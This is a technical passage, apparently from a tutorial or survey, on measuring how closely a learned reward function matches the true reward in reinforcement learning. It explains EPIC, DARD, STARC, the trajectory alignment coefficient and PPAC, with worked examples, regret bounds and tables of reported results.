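However, the plain difference between two rewards can be badly misleading. In the corridor with a goal at the end, the true reward and the version shaped with $V^*$ differ on five of the eight possible moves but rank all policies the same way. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for reaching the goal differ by only 0.02, but an agent trained on the second would avoid the goal. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *STARC* that two rewards can be far apart and order all policies identically, or very close and order them in opposite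 ways.

### Removing shaping before comparing

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which ignores differences due to potential-based shaping or scale. The first step converts each reward function to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\bar R(s')-\bar R(s)-\gamma\bar R$$

Here $\bar R(s)$ is the average reward for going from state $s$ to a randomly drawn state with a randomly drawn action, and $\bar R$ is the same average over all starting states. Suppose the true reward is zero everywhere, and someone shapes it with potentials of 0 for state 1 and 10 for state 2. With $\gamma=0.9$, moving from state 1 to state 2 now earns 9. The averages are 4.5 from state 1, −5.5 from state 2 and −0.5 overall, so the standard form of that reward is

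$$9+0.9\times(-5.5)-4.5-0.9\times(-0.5)=0$$

The shaping has disappeared, although the calculation never used the potentials themselves.

The second step draws many transitions from a chosen coverage distribution, such as the moves of a random policy, and computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards on them. Correlation ignores positive scaling. The third step turns it into a distance between 0 and 1:

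$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones 0.71 and opposite ones 1.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the reward loss, the part of the regret that remains with a perfect optimiser:

$$G_R(\pi^*_R)-G_R(\pi^*_{\hat R})\le\frac{16K\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

$\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the typical size of the true reward. $K$ measures how well the data cover the two best policies. At any time step, neither policy may make a transition more than $K$ times as often as that transition appears in the coverage distribution. The bound also holds in a new environment, with that environment's $K$.

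The bound is loose, though. Suppose the reward at each step is between −1 and 1, its typical size is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $K$ is 10. A distance of 0.01 then guarantees a loss of at most 160, but the returns of any two policies can't differ by more than 200 anyway. The theorem shows that the loss goes to zero as the distance does, but it rarely gives a useful number for a particular learned reward.

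A three-by-three grid shows what EPIC can add to a rollout test. Two reward functions, Path and Cliff, have the same best policy if the agent never slips. In Cliff, the middle row runs beside squares with a penalty of 4. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff takes the top row and accepts a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of landing on those squares. A rollout test without slipping might find no difference between the two rewards, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.85, so two rewards can have a fairly high correlation and still differ in a way that matters.

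A simpler measure is the correlation between the two rewards' total returns over whole episodes, which quantifies what scatter plots like those of Ibarz and colleagues show. It works if all episodes start in the same state and never end. If starting states vary, shaping adds a different amount to each episode's return. In a task where a point moves along a line, this measure gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC correctly gave a distance of less than 0.001.

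### Rare states

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to make these measures fail. It equals the true reward in the PointMaze task except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The table gives EPIC distances from the true reward, computed on transitions from a random policy, an expert or a mixture of the two.

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture |
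|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 |

Mirage looks better than any of the learned rewards when scored on data from only the random policy or only the expert. The random policy rarely gets around the wall, and the expert goes straight to the goal. The mixture sometimes gets around the wall and then wanders, so it reaches the spot often enough to reveal the problem. The other three rewards rank in the same order on all three datasets, and that order matches the ranking by the returns of policies trained from scratch.

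A rollout test did expose Mirage as a bad reward, since policies trained on it performed about as badly as those trained on the worse AIRL reward. The rollout test has an advantage over any distance computed on fixed data, because reinforcement learning trains the policy to seek out states with high learned reward, while a fixed set of transitions contains such states only by chance.

### Small test errors and large regret

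The same problem affects the most common check on a learned reward, which is to measure its error on held-out data. Skalse and colleagues note that this check shows only whether the reward is accurate on similar data, and that optimising the reward changes which situations occur.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 transitions, and the learned reward is exactly right on all but one. In that transition, a robot stands in a certain corner, and the learned reward is 10 when the true reward is 0. The average error is 0.001. Doing the task earns 1 per step, so with $\gamma=0.9$ its return is 10. Standing in the corner forever has a learned return of 100, so the best policy for the learned reward goes there and earns almost no true return.

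A short calculation shows how the test error and the regret are related. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average absolute error on the test data, and let $K$ limit, as before, how much more often a policy makes any transition than the test data do. The policy's average error per step is then at most $K\varepsilon$, so its learned and true returns differ by at most $K\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Applying this to the best policies for both rewards gives

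$$G_R(\pi^*_R)-G_R(\pi^*_{\hat R})\le\frac{2K\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The corner makes up one ten-thousandth of the data but almost all of the new policy's behaviour, so $K$ is about 10,000 and the bound is 200. The whole task is worth only 10, so this bound guarantees nothing. An average error below 0.0001 would rule out this particular trap, because the learned reward there would have to be less than 1 per step. A low enough error guarantees low regret if the test data cover everything the policy might do, but that error may be far smaller than anyone can achieve or measure.

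Overestimates are especially dangerous because training steers the policy towards them. If the learned reward had undervalued the corner by 10, the average error would have been the same, but the policy would have avoided the corner. Underestimates do harm when they affect the behaviour the task requires.

### Transitions that cannot happen

EPIC's standard form averages over jumps from each state to randomly drawn states, including jumps that are physically impossible, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. This isn't a problem for a reward written as a formula, but a learned reward was never trained on impossible jumps, so its values for them are close to arbitrary.

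*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) proposes a distance called DARD that replaces the random jumps with moves from a model of the environment. To standardise the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$, DARD averages over the states the agent could reach in one step from $s$ and those it could reach in one step from $s'$. One term still pairs a state from the first group with one from the second. Moving between them may not be possible, but they are usually close together. The rest of the calculation is the same as in EPIC.

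They tested both distances on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, by training policies on each reward in five complete runs of the experiment. The distances below use transitions from random actions. Policies trained on the true reward had a mean return of 82.4.

| Reward | EPIC | DARD | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward with shaping | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Same, but noise on impossible moves | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
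| Trained directly on the shaped reward | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

The second row tests the explanation. Its noise can't affect any policy in this environment, yet it produces the largest EPIC distance in the table. EPIC also ranks the two learned rewards in the wrong order, while DARD ranks them correctly. But their DARD distances are close together, even though policies trained on one reward score two and a half times as much as those trained on the other. DARD is useful here for ranking rewards, but the size of the distance is a poor guide to how much performance a policy will lose.

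DARD works badly when all moves from a state earn nearly the same reward, because noise in the learned reward can then be larger than the real differences between moves. This happens, for example, when a robot makes many small movements and is rewarded for being close to its goal. Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in PointMaze. DARD also assumes that the environment stays roughly the same. The impossible jumps that cause trouble for EPIC also let EPIC cover changes such as a missing wall.

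### Bounding regret from both sides

STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances between reward functions in one particular environment. It removes harmless differences in shaping, in scale, and in how reward is split among an action's possible outcomes when the average stays the same. For example, if an action leads to two outcomes equally often, a reward of 1 for each has the same average effect as 2 for one and 0 for the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that two reward functions rank all policies in an environment the same way if and only if they have no other differences.

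One version standardises the reward with the value function $V^\pi$ of any fixed policy, such as one that acts at random:

$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big]-V^\pi(s)$$

The average is over the next states the action can lead to. The result is the action's advantage, now measured against the fixed policy instead of the best one. STARC scales both sets of advantages to the same overall size and then measures the distance between them.

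Skalse and colleagues use a stricter kind of regret than the rollout test does. They consider every change from one policy to another that doesn't lower the learned return, and look for the one that loses the most true return. They divide this loss by the gap between the best and worst possible true returns. Calling the result $W$ and the STARC distance $d$, they proved that

$$L\,d\le W\le U\,d$$

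for positive constants $L$ and $U$ that depend on the environment and the version of STARC, but not on the rewards. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case regret. The theorem doesn't supply convenient values for the constants, so a distance of 0.1 can't be read as a 10 percent loss.

The reward that wrongly ranks A over C over B has no regret in a rollout test, but moving from B to C raises the learned reward from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0. That drop is half the range of true returns, so $W$ is at least 0.5 and the STARC distance can't be zero.

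Gleave and colleagues remarked that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. Their remark and the lower bound are both correct, because STARC computes a new distance for each environment. Their example was an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does, so regret is always zero. EPIC doesn't depend on the environment's dynamics, so it can still give two rewards a large distance there. If those rewards depend only on the state, STARC gives them a distance of zero, because no action has an advantage over any other.

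Because STARC distance depends on the environment, it can miss a reward that fails when the environment changes. In the original corridor, a stored table of exact advantages has a STARC distance of zero from the true reward. The table misleads the agent once someone swaps the controls, but experimenters would have to recompute the distance with the new controls to detect this. EPIC's distance, with broad enough data, is above zero even before the swap.

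Skalse and colleagues generated small random environments with 32 states and four actions, and calculated distances for 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation with the regret of the best policies was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. A different way of measuring size and distance raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while a poor choice of these measures lowered the EPIC version's correlation to 0.052. Implementation details can therefore matter more than the choice between the three methods. The environments were small enough for exact calculation, so the results include no errors from training.

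Estimation is harder on a simulated robot. In Reacher, the exact STARC distance from the true reward is 0 for a shaped version and 2 for the negated reward. Skalse and colleagues estimated these distances from samples as 0.90 and 1.71. Their estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target and 1.38 for a random reward, so the four rewards were still in the right order. They attribute the shaped reward's inflated distance to noise, which adds to the measured difference and doesn't average out.

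### Comparing rankings when nobody knows the true reward

EPIC, DARD and STARC need the true reward, or at least a trusted substitute. Gleave and colleagues suggest that, when neither is available, researchers could compare rewards learned by different methods and put more trust in a large group that agrees. But rewards learned from the same biased labels may agree because they share an error.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a person's ranking of recorded behaviour as the standard. Their trajectory alignment coefficient compares it with the ranking by return under the candidate reward. If $P$ pairs of recordings are in the same order in both rankings and $Q$ pairs are in opposite orders, the coefficient without ties is

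$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

The coefficient is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Suppose a reward function gives a car 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Driving that succeeds 90 percent of the time and crashes 10 percent of the time has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would prefer to stay parked. These four options form six pairs, and if people agree with the reward on the other five, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

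The recordings in each pair need to start in the same situation, or shaping could change which one ranks higher. They also need to be varied, and Muslimani and colleagues recommend ones that show visibly different behaviour, such as those of agents partly trained on different rewards. In the grid with food and water that Singh and colleagues used, coefficients based on 12 recordings correlated highly with those based on 1,200.

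They then asked 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for this grid. A program, instead of a human expert, ranked the 12 recordings by the true measure of success. Participants chose the reward that trained better policies 65 percent of the time when they had only the reward functions and the ranked recordings, and 93 percent of the time when they also had the coefficients. The researchers determined which reward was better by training agents with three algorithms and many settings, so they still relied on the rollout test to judge the new measure.

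In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people used the coefficient to help them write rewards. Their policies succeeded more often and they reported 30 percent less mental effort than without it, though they still went through about 40 versions of the reward.

A September 2026 paper, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, uses the coefficient instead of a rollout test. Its method learns rewards for pandemic rules, insulin dosing and traffic control, where training any policy takes a lot of compute. The paper also argues that a trained policy shows only the behaviour the reward ranks highest, while the coefficient covers the whole ranking. On one of the two insulin tasks, the learned reward scored 0.85, compared with 0.27 for a reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description.

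A reward can rank nearly all recordings correctly and still train a bad policy, which weakens the argument about the whole ranking. Suppose a reward ranks 500 recordings perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. Only 499 of the 124,750 pairs are then in the wrong order, and the coefficient is 0.992, but a strong optimiser would still push the policy towards the worst recording. In the September paper, the 500 recordings come from a policy at different stages of training on the true reward. That training does not push the policy to exploit flaws in a learned reward, so the recordings may not contain the behaviour that would reveal those flaws.

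### Ranking policies automatically

Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on automatically ranked policies, argue that pairs of recordings give too coarse a test. Their policy preference alignment coefficient (PPAC) starts from the same kind of data and builds a series of policies from worse to better:

1. Estimate the long-run value of each action to an expert, using the preferred recordings.
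2. Clone the rejected recordings to get the first policy.
3. Make actions with a higher estimated value more likely, and repeat until the policy approaches the expert's.
4. Run a selection of these policies and rank them by their return under the candidate reward.

PPAC is the rank correlation between this ranking and the order in which the policies were built. Computing it requires training several policies and running them in the environment, but no reinforcement learning on the candidate reward. The same policies can be reused to test any number of rewards.

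The method assumes that all the preferred recordings come from a single expert who behaves optimally under the true reward. People's choices between clips don't guarantee this, because the better of two clips can still be bad. If the "expert" is mediocre, the series leads towards mediocre behaviour, and PPAC may penalise a correct reward for favouring something better. Rewards like those of T-REX, which are meant to train policies that surpass the demonstrator, are most likely to be penalised this way.

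Wang and colleagues tested the measures on rewards they had damaged to different degrees. The table shows the results for HalfCheetah, the running task. Lower is better for STARC, and higher is better for the other two.

| Reward | STARC, estimated | Trajectory alignment | PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
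| Large bonus for a second goal | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Random | 1.89 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

PPAC ranks the rewards in the intended order. The estimated STARC distance from the true reward is larger for the shaped reward than for a reward with a small added goal, although the exact distance for the shaped reward would be zero. The theory behind STARC is sound, but its guarantee helps little when the estimate is this poor.

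The comparison is unfair to trajectory alignment. Every pair compared a recording of a good policy with one of a mediocre policy, so almost any reward that favours the good policy scores 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking more varied behaviour. Wang and colleagues don't report returns for policies trained on the damaged rewards, so the table shows that PPAC detects the damage but not whether it predicts performance.

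PPAC doesn't correct for the information in episode endings either. In a grid task where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, a constant reward scored −0.94, probably because better policies finish sooner and so collect less of a positive constant. A constant of −1 would then score about +0.94, even though it contains no information about keys or doors.

### Combining direct scores with a rollout test

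A direct score is most useful for explaining a bad rollout result. If a policy does poorly but the reward has a very small distance from the true one on broad data, the optimiser is the more likely cause. If the distance is large, as it was for the AIRL rewards in PointMaze, more training probably won't help. EPIC is also quick enough to use throughout reward learning. Gleave and colleagues computed a rough version for their point-on-a-line task in 17 seconds. In PointMaze, the distance closely tracked the regret as the rewards improved.

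None of the distances can show how easy a reward is to learn from, because they are designed to ignore shaping. In the hundred-square corridor, the distance between the true and shaped rewards is zero, yet an agent takes thousands more moves to learn from one than from the other. Wulfe and colleagues saw a smaller effect in a task where an agent avoids bouncing balls. Policies trained on the shaped reward had a mean return of 12.0, compared with 9.6 for those trained on the true reward. Someone choosing a reward for a particular robot and training budget still has to train policies.

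Agreement with the true reward also predicts policy performance only roughly when the learned rewards are far from perfect. *FOUNDER* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) compared five ways of turning written commands into rewards for simulated robots. The reward with the highest rank correlation with the true reward, 0.54, also trained the best policies, with an average score of 0.81. But a reward with a correlation of 0.40 trained policies that scored 0.57, while one with a correlation of 0.12 trained policies that scored 0.60. The correlations cover seven tasks and the scores cover 19, which could explain part of the mismatch.

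How people use a reward matters too. In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, a reward model ranked possible robot movements from predicted videos, and its ranking matched recorded executions for only 57.8 percent of pairs. The researchers used the model to replace training examples for behaviour cloning, but only when the predicted improvement was large and a second model didn't flag the prediction as too optimistic. The cloned policy's success rate rose from 73.25 to 76.25 percent. Reinforcement learning on the same reward would have been riskier, because the policy could have learned movements that the model overrated.

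Researchers who can run both tests can also combine them. They can train a policy on the learned reward, add its trajectories to the coverage data and compute the distance again. With Mirage, if the policy found the spot behind the wall that the original recordings had missed, the new data would include it and the distance would rise.
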